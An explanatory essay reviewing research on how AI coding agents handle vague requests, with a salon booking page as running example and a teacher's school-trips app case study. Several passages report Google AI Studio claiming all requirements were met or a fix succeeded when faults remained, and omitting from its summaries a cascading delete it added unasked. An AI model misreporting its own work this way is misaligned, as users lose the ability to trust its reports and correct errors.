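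Separating the search for missing information from the coding seems to help. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4% of incomplete issues with the two separated, against 61.2% for a single agent that did both. A coding agent may overlook missing information while working on the next step, but the abstract reports only the scores, not the reason for them. *CONTRA* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, among others. It reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including the one in *Ask or Assume?*, still often fail to ask necessary questions.

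### Which questions help

An agent that asks questions can still ask about the wrong things. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details hurt most and which questions users can answer, then trained a small model on the results.

The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the same 500 issues, each time leaving out different kinds of information. On a sample of 700 rewrites, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7%. Missing error information, such as the exact error message, had the strongest link with failure, followed by missing advice on how to make the change. The margins of error overlap, so this order is uncertain. It also wouldn't apply to a new booking page, which has no error messages yet.

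The researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the original issue but not in the rewrite. They then looked for features that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

| What answerable questions do | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for something the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Ask for an exact value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
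| Ask for little | A ten-line script that triggers the fault | A description of the whole architecture |
| Ask for something the user can do or see | The output of a test run | What would happen after a redesign |

The statistical differences between the two groups were small. The examples on the left suit programmers, but a salon owner has probably never heard of a stack trace, the list of steps a program was carrying out when it failed.

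The trained model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-5. It learned first from 3,000 examples and then by trial and error. During the second stage, the reward for each set of questions depended equally on four things: whether their answers were missing from the issue, whether they were specific to that issue, whether the user could answer them, and whether they concerned the kinds of information most closely linked with success. CLARITI wrote the questions, GPT-5 answered them from the full issue, and a separate agent did the coding.

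| Who asked | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three of the 250 issues, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered 75% of the lost performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable.

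In one issue, a documentation tool put unwanted spaces into its PDF files. CLARITI first generated a request for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, which anyone can send. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting program that few users would know. In another issue, CLARITI generated no questions, and GPT-5's were all unanswerable.

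Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version without the reward for answerable questions. It solved only 24.4% of the issues, barely more than an agent that asked nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the work, but their figures make this doubtful. That version's share of answerable questions was 34%, only three points below CLARITI's. A model that learned only from the examples had a higher share than CLARITI, 38%, and solved just 24.2% of the issues. Something else must explain most of CLARITI's advantage, perhaps how many questions each version asked or how useful the answers were.

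### One message or several

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding models and agents on 750 programming problems, each made unclear in three ways: removing its goal, removing a necessary condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The models and agents questioned a simulated user who answered from a script.

GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions, each after an average of 1.5 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, each after an average of 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to put all its questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might send a question about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only later send another about the sort order.

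In the salon example, each question takes two minutes of the owner's time. Suppose a minute and a half of that is the interruption and half a minute is the question itself. Ten separate questions then take 20 minutes, while ten questions in one message take six and a half. If the agent asks nothing and each guess is 90% likely to be right, as assumed earlier, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. If one 15-minute round of feedback fixes everything, guessing takes the owner about ten minutes on average, which is less than answering the questions one at a time but more than answering them all together.

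Li and colleagues also measured how well a model does when it doesn't ask. GPT-4o solved 89% of the clear problems and 9% of the unclear ones. Among the unclear problems, it solved 7% of those with vague terms and 10% of each of the other two kinds. These percentages are consistent with a set of 164 problems, so the gap between vague terms and each of the other kinds would be about half a dozen problems.

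A fall of 80 points is extreme. When Akli and colleagues deleted one constraint from similar short exercises, the share of correct programs fell by about 12 points. Removing the whole goal of an exercise leaves a model with little information about what to build, whereas "a booking page for a hair salon" at least makes clear what the page is for. ClarEval is therefore better evidence of how models ask questions than of how much an ordinary omission reduces the share of correct programs.

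### When to ask

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on the answer)

If the answer affects 60% of what the agent has done, at most 40% of the original benefit is left. To test this, the researchers removed a piece of information from a task and gave it to the agent at a set point. On short tasks that required several software tools, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded 40% of the time, counting the best of three attempts. They succeeded 78% of the time when they learned it a tenth of the way through the work, but only 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through.

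Late answers were less of a problem for code. When repairing existing programs, agents succeeded 46% of the time without the missing goal, 86% when they learned it after a tenth of the work and 71% when they learned it after nine tenths. Even a late answer was better than none here, although the paper's abstract says that an answer past the midpoint is worse than none. Both comparisons rest on about 20 combinations of model and task, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An agent can rewrite code it has already produced, so a late question about a booking page is probably still worth asking.

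An agent can also ask too early, because some gaps appear only once it has looked around. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the hidden gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it saw only the task description. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there, while Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder also asked about things that were in the code. The best time to ask therefore seems to be after the agent has read whatever is available and before it starts building. For a new booking page with no files, that means straight away. GPT-5.6 Luna's results on freelance jobs support this, since it did better when it settled the requirements before coding.

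After asking questions, the agent has to use the answers. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 480 whole projects from vague requests and let them question a simulated user. Asking helped, but the agents still did worse than those given the full requirements at the start, and agents that uncovered more requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests. Peng and colleagues think the main difficulty is remembering the answers over a long job and turning them into a program whose parts fit together. A salon owner who has explained the cancellation rule should still test it by trying to cancel an appointment in the finished program.

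### Questions a non-expert can answer

The simulated users in these studies answered from descriptions of programming tasks, many of them issues that programmers had written. A salon owner might not understand the agent's questions. If the agent asks "Should the appointments table have a unique constraint on stylist and start time?", the owner can guess, say "whatever you think", or give up. In each case the agent learns nothing about the salon, even though the owner knows what should happen when two people want the same appointment.

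Most technical choices that matter to the salon owner have an effect that someone at the salon will eventually see. The agent can describe that effect and ask the owner about it, without explaining the mechanism.

| Technical question | The same choice as the owner would see it |
|---|---|
| Should the table have a unique constraint on stylist and start time? | Two customers tap Anna's ten o'clock slot at once. Does the second see "just taken", or do you choose between them? |
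| Soft delete or hard delete? | When a customer cancels, does the appointment disappear from the diary or stay there, crossed out? |
| Which roles need read access to customer records? | Can Anna see the telephone numbers of another stylist's customers? |
| Which algorithm should protect the passwords? | No question. The agent should use a sound current method |

In the last row, the owner has no preference about password protection beyond wanting it to work, so asking would leave a technical decision to the person least able to make it. Asking also can't uncover a requirement the user has never heard of, such as guarding against charging a customer twice, unless the agent already knows enough to raise it.

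Describing the consequences makes a question longer but can still save time overall. Suppose the new wording adds half a minute to the two-minute question and raises the owner's chance of giving a useful answer from 50% to 95%. If a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess takes 15 minutes to repair, the reworded question takes 2.5 minutes and saves 2.85 on average. The technical version takes 2 minutes and saves only 1.5, so it isn't worth asking.

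Ready-made options can mislead too. An owner who wants customers to join a waiting list may choose "just taken" because nobody mentioned a list. Adding "or something else?" at the end is an easy way to invite other answers. Recommending an option helps people who have no view, but it probably also leads some people to accept an option they would have rejected had they thought about it. None of the studies above tested this kind of wording on people without programming training, so the argument for it depends on the reasoning here and on the general finding that questions about visible things are easier to answer.

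### Wishes that have not formed yet

A clear question can still fail if the user doesn't know the answer yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the formal draft and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what kind, and the user doesn't know. The user then finds a very emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant, and realises only after several more turns that the essay should be restrained in feeling but personally revealing.

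Kim and colleagues built a simulated user whose wishes form a tree from general to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". The user can ask only for wishes it has already discovered. It discovers a more specific one when the model asks about that wish directly or shows something that fits it. Near misses also help, because people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want. The open question "what type of pet?" doesn't help, because the user can't answer it yet, but asking "a cat, perhaps?" or showing a drawing of a cat helps the user discover a more specific wish.

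The researchers used this simulated user to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A response earned one point for each wish it helped the user discover and lost up to one point for being too long. The trained models learned to offer varied options while the user was unsure and to refine the work once the wishes were clear. In tests on creative writing, technical writing and drawing, they scored over 10% higher than the comparison models, and their conversations were up to 40% shorter.

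Telling a model to help users discover what they want gave mixed results. With that instruction, Qwen offered concrete options, and the share of wishes discovered in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama mainly asked questions that the user couldn't answer, and the share of wishes discovered in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%.

Kim and colleagues designed the simulated user to be unable to answer open questions, so the simulation partly assumes what it is meant to test. Their study with 75 real people is therefore more convincing. Participants completed writing tasks with different models, without knowing which was which, and were more satisfied and finished sooner with the trained one. None of them built software, although the gains in simulation extended to web development.

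For the salon, this approach would mean showing the owner two or three rough versions of the calendar, perhaps one with the stylists' photographs, one with only their names, and one that offers the first free appointment with any stylist. The owner, who realized they wanted photographs only after seeing a finished page, could have found this out before the agent built it. The examples might also give the owner a preference they didn't have before. The simulated user can discover only preferences already in its tree, and these never change, whereas a real owner may settle for the first version that looks good.

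### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including when a request is incomplete. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec recommend something close to the calculation above. In a conversation, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption, which depends partly on how easily an action can be undone, against the inconvenience of asking. It should normally attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the task is too uncertain. It should also state its assumptions where they matter. The Model Spec also warns against doing too much. For example, if a user asks for a translation, the model shouldn't change anything else about the text.

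Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should start from what the user probably wants, including standards they would never think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. Someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible reading and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long jobs, where waiting for a reply wastes a lot of time, it should try to keep working while it waits and make its choices clear and reversible, but pause before doing anything destructive.

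The two documents would often lead to the same behaviour, because both expect a model to fill in ordinary details without asking and to be more careful when a mistake is hard to undo. OpenAI puts more weight on making a first attempt and stating the assumptions behind it, while Anthropic puts more on working out what the user meant. Given the salon owner's sentence, a model following either document would make the page work on a phone without asking. Under OpenAI's rule, it would probably build the page and add, "I assumed that customers can cancel up to 24 hours before." Under Anthropic's, it might ask about cancellations first if it thought salons' policies varied too much for one reading to be the most plausible.

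Stating an assumption is often a good compromise. The owner can read it in a few seconds and has to reply only if it is wrong. The owner also learns of a wrong guess immediately instead of from an annoyed customer. But a model can list only the assumptions it identifies, and agents' reports on their own work are often unreliable.

Written rules don't guarantee that the AI will ask first, either. In the recorded sessions, Claude Code rarely asked questions. The owner can try to change this by adding to the request, "Before you build anything, ask me in one message about whatever my customers or staff would notice, and list what else you are assuming." In Ambig-SWE, a prompt that encouraged questions made the best model much better at asking at the right times but had no effect on one of the others.

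## Writing the specification first

Cristina Mancas teaches children aged 6 to 11 at a school in Bucharest and has no background in software development. In 2026 she wanted an app for managing school trips, so she wrote a document of about 800 words and gave it to Google AI Studio, a website where Google's Gemini models build apps from written descriptions. She and a computer scientist, Christian Mancas, report the project in two papers, so she is both the app's user and one of the people judging whether it worked.

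*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) reproduces the document, which was in Romanian. Most of it is rules that any teacher at the school would know. A class has 10 to 27 pupils, a pupil belongs to at most one class a year, and only the pupils of a class can join its trips. The document also requires a list of pupils who haven't paid by the day before a trip and totals per trip, class and school, and it describes the menus in some detail.

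The teacher was better prepared than most non-experts. She was skilled at using apps made with Microsoft Access, a database program, and much of the document uses Access vocabulary. Her co-author added four technical sentences, for example on how the database should link its tables.

### Fifty corrections

The first version took about seven minutes to build and came with a summary stating that the app followed all the specified requirements. The two authors then spent more than 24 hours testing it and found many faults, some of which broke written rules.

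| Fault in the first version | What the document had asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The app ran in a web browser and only imitated Access | An Access application | Still a web app at the end |
| Users could type in any date of birth, even a future one | Pupils born after 2013 and at least six years old | Fixed at the second attempt |
| The headings of a financial table were one column out of place | Totals per trip | Fixed at the first attempt |
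| Lists appeared in no useful order | Nothing | Fixed at the first attempt |
| A class could go on a trip years after it had ended | Nothing | Fixed at the first attempt |

*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes the corrections. The first message had 50 numbered points: 27 faults, 10 improvements and 13 general rules for any database app. Eleven of the faults concerned the order of a list, which the original document did not mention. One sentence could have covered all eleven, and the general rules included such a sentence.

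The date of birth took longer to fix. The form's calendar blocked dates before 2013, but users could get around it by typing. The first message described this fault and added that the app must enforce its rules however a value is entered. The tool again reported success, yet users could still type in any date. A second complaint added that nobody lives less than a day or more than 140 years, and the next version rejected the impossible dates. The first repair failed even though the user had stated both the symptom and the rule. The length of the message may have contributed, since models follow long lists of requirements less reliably.

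The second message had nine points and the third had six. After the third, the authors retested the whole app for more than 20 hours and found no new faults. The finished app stores schools, classes, pupils, trips and payments, lists late payers, and produces reports with subtotals. It can also enrol pupils in bulk or copy a class. The teacher has shared it with colleagues.

The project reportedly took more than 56 hours of human work and a little over three hours of the tool's time. As a benchmark, Christian Mancas had built an Access app from the same document in about four hours. That figure doesn't include comparable testing, so the totals can't be compared directly, but they show that nearly all of the human work went into checking.

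The paper concludes that even non-developers can get a bug-free app. This is too strong for one project in which a developer did about a fifth of the work. Its authors also accepted a misleading menu name because of a deadline, and they don't report what the colleagues thought of the app.

A teacher working alone could have missed one of the problems the developer found. The tool had set up the database so that deleting a county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, along with the pupils' enrolments. Nobody had asked for this, and the tool's first two summaries didn't mention it. The third did, but only as a technical term in its description of a new export file. Christian Mancas found the problem while testing that file. The authors then asked the tool to remove the setting from the file, and the tool's reply mentions only that file, so deleting a county in the app itself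 may still delete all those records.

### From a wish to a task list

The teacher wrote the document herself, but several tools now have the agent draft it. In spec-driven development, the user and the agent agree on a written specification before the agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, nearly all added since 2025.

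GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro are two of the best-known tools for writing the specification first. Both produce a series of text files, each based on the one before.

| Step | Spec Kit | Kiro | What a salon owner could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The user describes what to build and why, and the agent writes the full specification | The agent writes user stories and conditions for accepting the result | Whether the rules match how the salon works |
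| Design | The user gives technical direction, and the agent writes a plan | The agent describes the parts of the program and how data moves between them | Very little |
| Task list | The agent divides the plan into small jobs | The agent does the same and links each job to a requirement | Whether any requirement has no job |
| Code | The agent works through the list | The agent works through the list | The finished page |

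GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) advises users to focus on the "what" and "why" in the first step and leave technical direction to the second. Before the first step, users can write a "constitution", a set of principles that apply to every later change. The Mancases' general rules would fit well there, because a rule like "sort every list sensibly" is useful in any app.

The user is supposed to read and correct each file before the agent continues. Kiro's guidance is to check that the requirements cover every scenario and unusual case, and then that the design meets all the requirements. But Kiro's documentation also describes a Quick Spec mode, in which the user answers questions at the start and the agent then writes all three files without stopping for approval.

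Kiro writes requirements in a fixed pattern: when a certain thing happens, the system shall respond in a certain way. Suppose the salon owner says, "I don't want people cancelling at the last minute." An agent can't test this, because the owner hasn't defined the last minute or said what should happen to someone who tries. A testable version would be:

WHEN a customer tries to cancel less than 24 hours before an appointment, THE SYSTEM SHALL keep the appointment and show the salon's telephone number.

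Anyone can now check whether the page meets the requirement. For an appointment at ten on Friday, cancelling at 9:59 on Thursday should work, and cancelling at 10:01 should bring up the telephone number. Rewriting the wish also makes the owner decide the time limit and what the page does after it has passed. If the agent rewrites it instead, it may decide both and present the result as the owner's requirement.

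The pattern doesn't help in choosing what to include. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, describes asking Kiro to fix a small bug. The agent turned the request into four user stories with 16 conditions, one of which required a function to handle unusual cases "gracefully". That requirement follows the pattern but is still too vague to test.

### Does the procedure improve the software?

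There is good evidence, for example from Li and colleagues' freelance jobs, that agents do better when they know the requirements. But expanding one sentence into three files doesn't necessarily give the agent new information. If the salon's owner never mentions the Monday closing and doesn't correct the draft, the agent will be guessing the opening hours in the specification, just as it would have in the code.

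There is little controlled evidence for the procedure itself. The closest test, *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026), gave agents 32 tasks in five existing software projects. In one condition, the agent started coding immediately. In another, it first wrote Spec Kit's specification, plan and task list. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the results from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability.

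The average score was 3.46 without the documents and 3.51 with them. Taghavi and Bhavani don't report a significance test, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Scores were higher with the documents in three projects and lower in two. The agents that wrote the documents also had 90 minutes per task instead of 40, which should have helped them.

A third version of the procedure checked each document against the project's files, for instance to make sure the plan didn't refer to files that don't exist. The AI judge scored it 3.66, a statistically significant improvement over the 3.51. But when people compared the finished work on six tasks without knowing which version was which, they cast 19 votes for the version without the checks, 8 for the version with them, and 33 for a tie. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks did harm, but the result is a reason to distrust small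 differences in the AI's scores.

The experiment's software also approved every plan automatically, so it didn't test what may be the most valuable part of the procedure, a person reading the agent's plan. The plan mode result in TiGanEval has the same limitation.

In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent worked out a program's expected behaviour and wrote it down before another agent started coding. The paper reports that agents without such a document tended to stop early, with budget left, because they wrongly believed they had finished. A written specification may therefore help an agent even if the user adds nothing to it, at least when the agent can discover the expected behaviour by investigating. An agent has much less to investigate when the user asks for something new, such as a booking page.

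Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specifications of 114 public projects on ten qualities, such as whether each requirement was unambiguous and verifiable. In the top third, 11.8% of commits fixed bugs, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But the projects with better specifications also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 for the others, and larger teams may both test more carefully and write better documents. Results for the number of bugs relative to program size were mixed, and Claudino and colleagues present the association only as a hypothesis for others to test.

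Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners. Most thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate the effect of specifications from that of improvements in the models over the same months. A team that had used the method for months wrote on Reddit that it "couldn't prove it improved the code". In that team's comparison, working from specifications took about twice as long as prompting directly and used two to three times as many tokens.

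Supporters cite much larger effects. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, mentions a 73% reduction in security defects from a method that gives the agent a fixed list of security rules. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the method's author evaluated it on their own system. Security is also an unusually favourable case because experts have already listed the common mistakes, while no such list exists for a particular salon's cancellation policy.

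Agarwal and colleagues suspect much of the benefit of writing a specification comes from having to think through the goals. They propose an experiment in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, some write one but withhold it, and some write none. If the second group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the thinking rather than the document. A study of non-experts could usefully add a fourth group that only approves a specification the agent has drafted.

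### Accepting and rejecting examples

A user can also specify software through examples of what it should do. A team that included Microsoft researchers introduced TiCoder, a research tool that works this way for single functions, in 2022. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with several tests, each with an input and an expected result. The user sees one test at a time and marks it right or wrong. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer.

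Suppose a programmer asks for a function that removes repeated numbers from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, one program might return 1, 2, 3, and another might return 1, 3. Both fit the request. The AI can use this list as a test and ask the user which output is correct, so the user doesn't have to notice the ambiguity in advance or read either program. The most useful tests divide the candidate programs evenly. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining programs, three answers are enough to choose one program out of eight.

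In a 2024 study by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 15 programmers were significantly more likely to judge generated code correctly when they used TiCoder, and they reported less mental effort. In a larger simulation with four models and two sets of Python exercises, the share of correct programs rose by an average of 46 percentage points within five answers from a simulated user. But the simulated user always knew the right answer, and all the real participants were programmers, so neither result shows how well the method would work for a non-expert building a whole app.

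The idea should suit non-experts if the examples are in plain language. An agent could ask the salon owner, "Anna has a colouring at ten on Friday. Another customer asks for Anna at eleven. Should the page refuse?" A yes would establish that a stylist can't see two customers at once and that a colouring lasts more than an hour, but not whether it takes 90 minutes or two hours. Each example settles only one case, so the agent needs more examples or a stated rule for the rest.

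By 2026, agents were writing most tests without this step. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied on agent-written tests, and many found it difficult or impossible to verify the code. Most of the practitioners who set or checked the conditions for accepting the result, or who reviewed the agent's tests, did not mention verification as a problem. This is only an association among a few volunteers, but it fits TiCoder's premise that expected results are easier for people to judge than programs are.

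### Is a complete specification a program?

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in a short note, "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'", that programming would become harder if machines accepted ordinary language, though many people assumed it would become easier. The strict rules of a formal notation prevent many kinds of nonsense that are easy to write in ordinary language without noticing.

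Programmers often object that writing a complete specification for an AI would take as much thought as writing the program, because both have to settle what happens in every situation. The user would save no effort and would be working in a less precise language.

Böckeler had a similar problem with a third tool, Tessl, which generates code from a specification that the user maintains. The same specification produced different code each time. Böckeler kept making it more specific to get more consistent results, and was reminded how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous specification.

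The school-trips document also illustrates Dijkstra's point. It states that a pupil can belong to at most one class "in any calendar year", but a child who finishes one class in June and starts the next in September belongs to two in the same calendar year. Read literally, the rule would stop every pupil from moving up. The authors evidently meant the year in which a class starts, and the tool seems to have applied the rule that way, since its records show pupils moving through successive classes. Neither paper mentions the problem, perhaps because anyone who knows how schools work would overlook it.

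The objection is weaker than it looks, because a specification can describe a result without describing how to produce it. "A pupil belongs to at most one class a year" is one sentence, but the app has to enforce it whether pupils join a class through a form, a bulk enrolment or a copy of another class. The dates of birth went wrong because the tool had enforced a one-sentence rule in the calendar but not in the text box next to it. The variation in Böckeler's code is also no problem for a user as long as every version behaves acceptably.

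The stronger reply is that users need to specify only what the model would otherwise get wrong. The teacher didn't ask for sample data, and the tool filled the app with real Romanian schools and plausible pupils, which delighted her and her co-author. It also added a search box and a column for the pupils' ages. She would have gained nothing by specifying these in advance, but specifying the order of the lists would have helped, because the tool's default order was wrong.

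In the salon calculation, the owner has to correct only one of the ten choices on average, and writing one sentence is far easier than writing a program. But the owner doesn't know beforehand which sentence to write. The Mancases could have specified the order of the lists in a few words, but they complained about it only after seeing lists in the wrong order. To correct a default, a user first has to know what it is, either from the finished software or from a description that the agent writes before building it.

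Some advice for non-programmers therefore asks for much less than a complete specification. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) recommends that doctors define a clear goal and the simplest version that would be useful, then add features through small, specific requests. It doesn't consider a full blueprint strictly necessary. This advice comes from early adopters, not from a test. It also suits small tools better than a database of pupils, where a wrong early decision about what to store can be hard to change. Doctors would still have to find the wrong defaults by trying out each version, as users did in the experiments on repeated feedback.

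Alenezi cites the software engineer Fred Brooks, who distinguished the difficulty of deciding what software should do from the difficulty of expressing it in code. On this view, AI removes much of the difficulty of writing code but leaves the difficulty of deciding what it should do. The school-trips project supports this. The teacher didn't have to learn a programming language, but she and her co-author still had to decide what should happen when a class plans two trips to different towns on the same day.

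### Approving what nobody has read

Users would find the wrong defaults if they read the agent's draft specification, but they often don't read it. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed each document together. In the 266 popular projects the researchers examined, bots had written 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications. People may have discussed the documents elsewhere, but the public record contains little sign of it.

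The documents are partly to blame. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for one medium-sized feature that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. A non-expert can't review the code instead, and may find the documents hard to understand as well as long. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications include details of how to build the software, although the guidance for Spec Kit and OpenSpec, another popular tool, is to leave these out. A salon owner who sees the names of functions and database tables on the first page may well give up before reaching the rule about cancellations.

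Approving a specification without reading it can be worse than having none. Suppose the agent writes, "Customers can cancel up to one hour before an appointment," and the owner clicks "Approve". The agent's guess is now a written requirement, and the code and tests will follow it. If the owner complains later, it will look from the record as if they changed their mind.

Having a second agent review the draft doesn't solve this. It might find that two rules contradict each other or that the document never mentions refunds, but only the owner can tell either agent how this salon treats late cancellations.

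The owner only needs to read the rules that the agent added, though. They already know the rules they stated, and the design and the task list contain little that they could correct. They could write, "Before you build, list every rule you added that I didn't ask for, in words my customers would understand, with an example of each." For the booking page, that list might be ten lines long. Nobody appears to have tested whether non-experts read such a list more carefully than a full specification. The list may also be incomplete. Google AI Studio's first two summaries, for example, left out the deletion of a county's schools.
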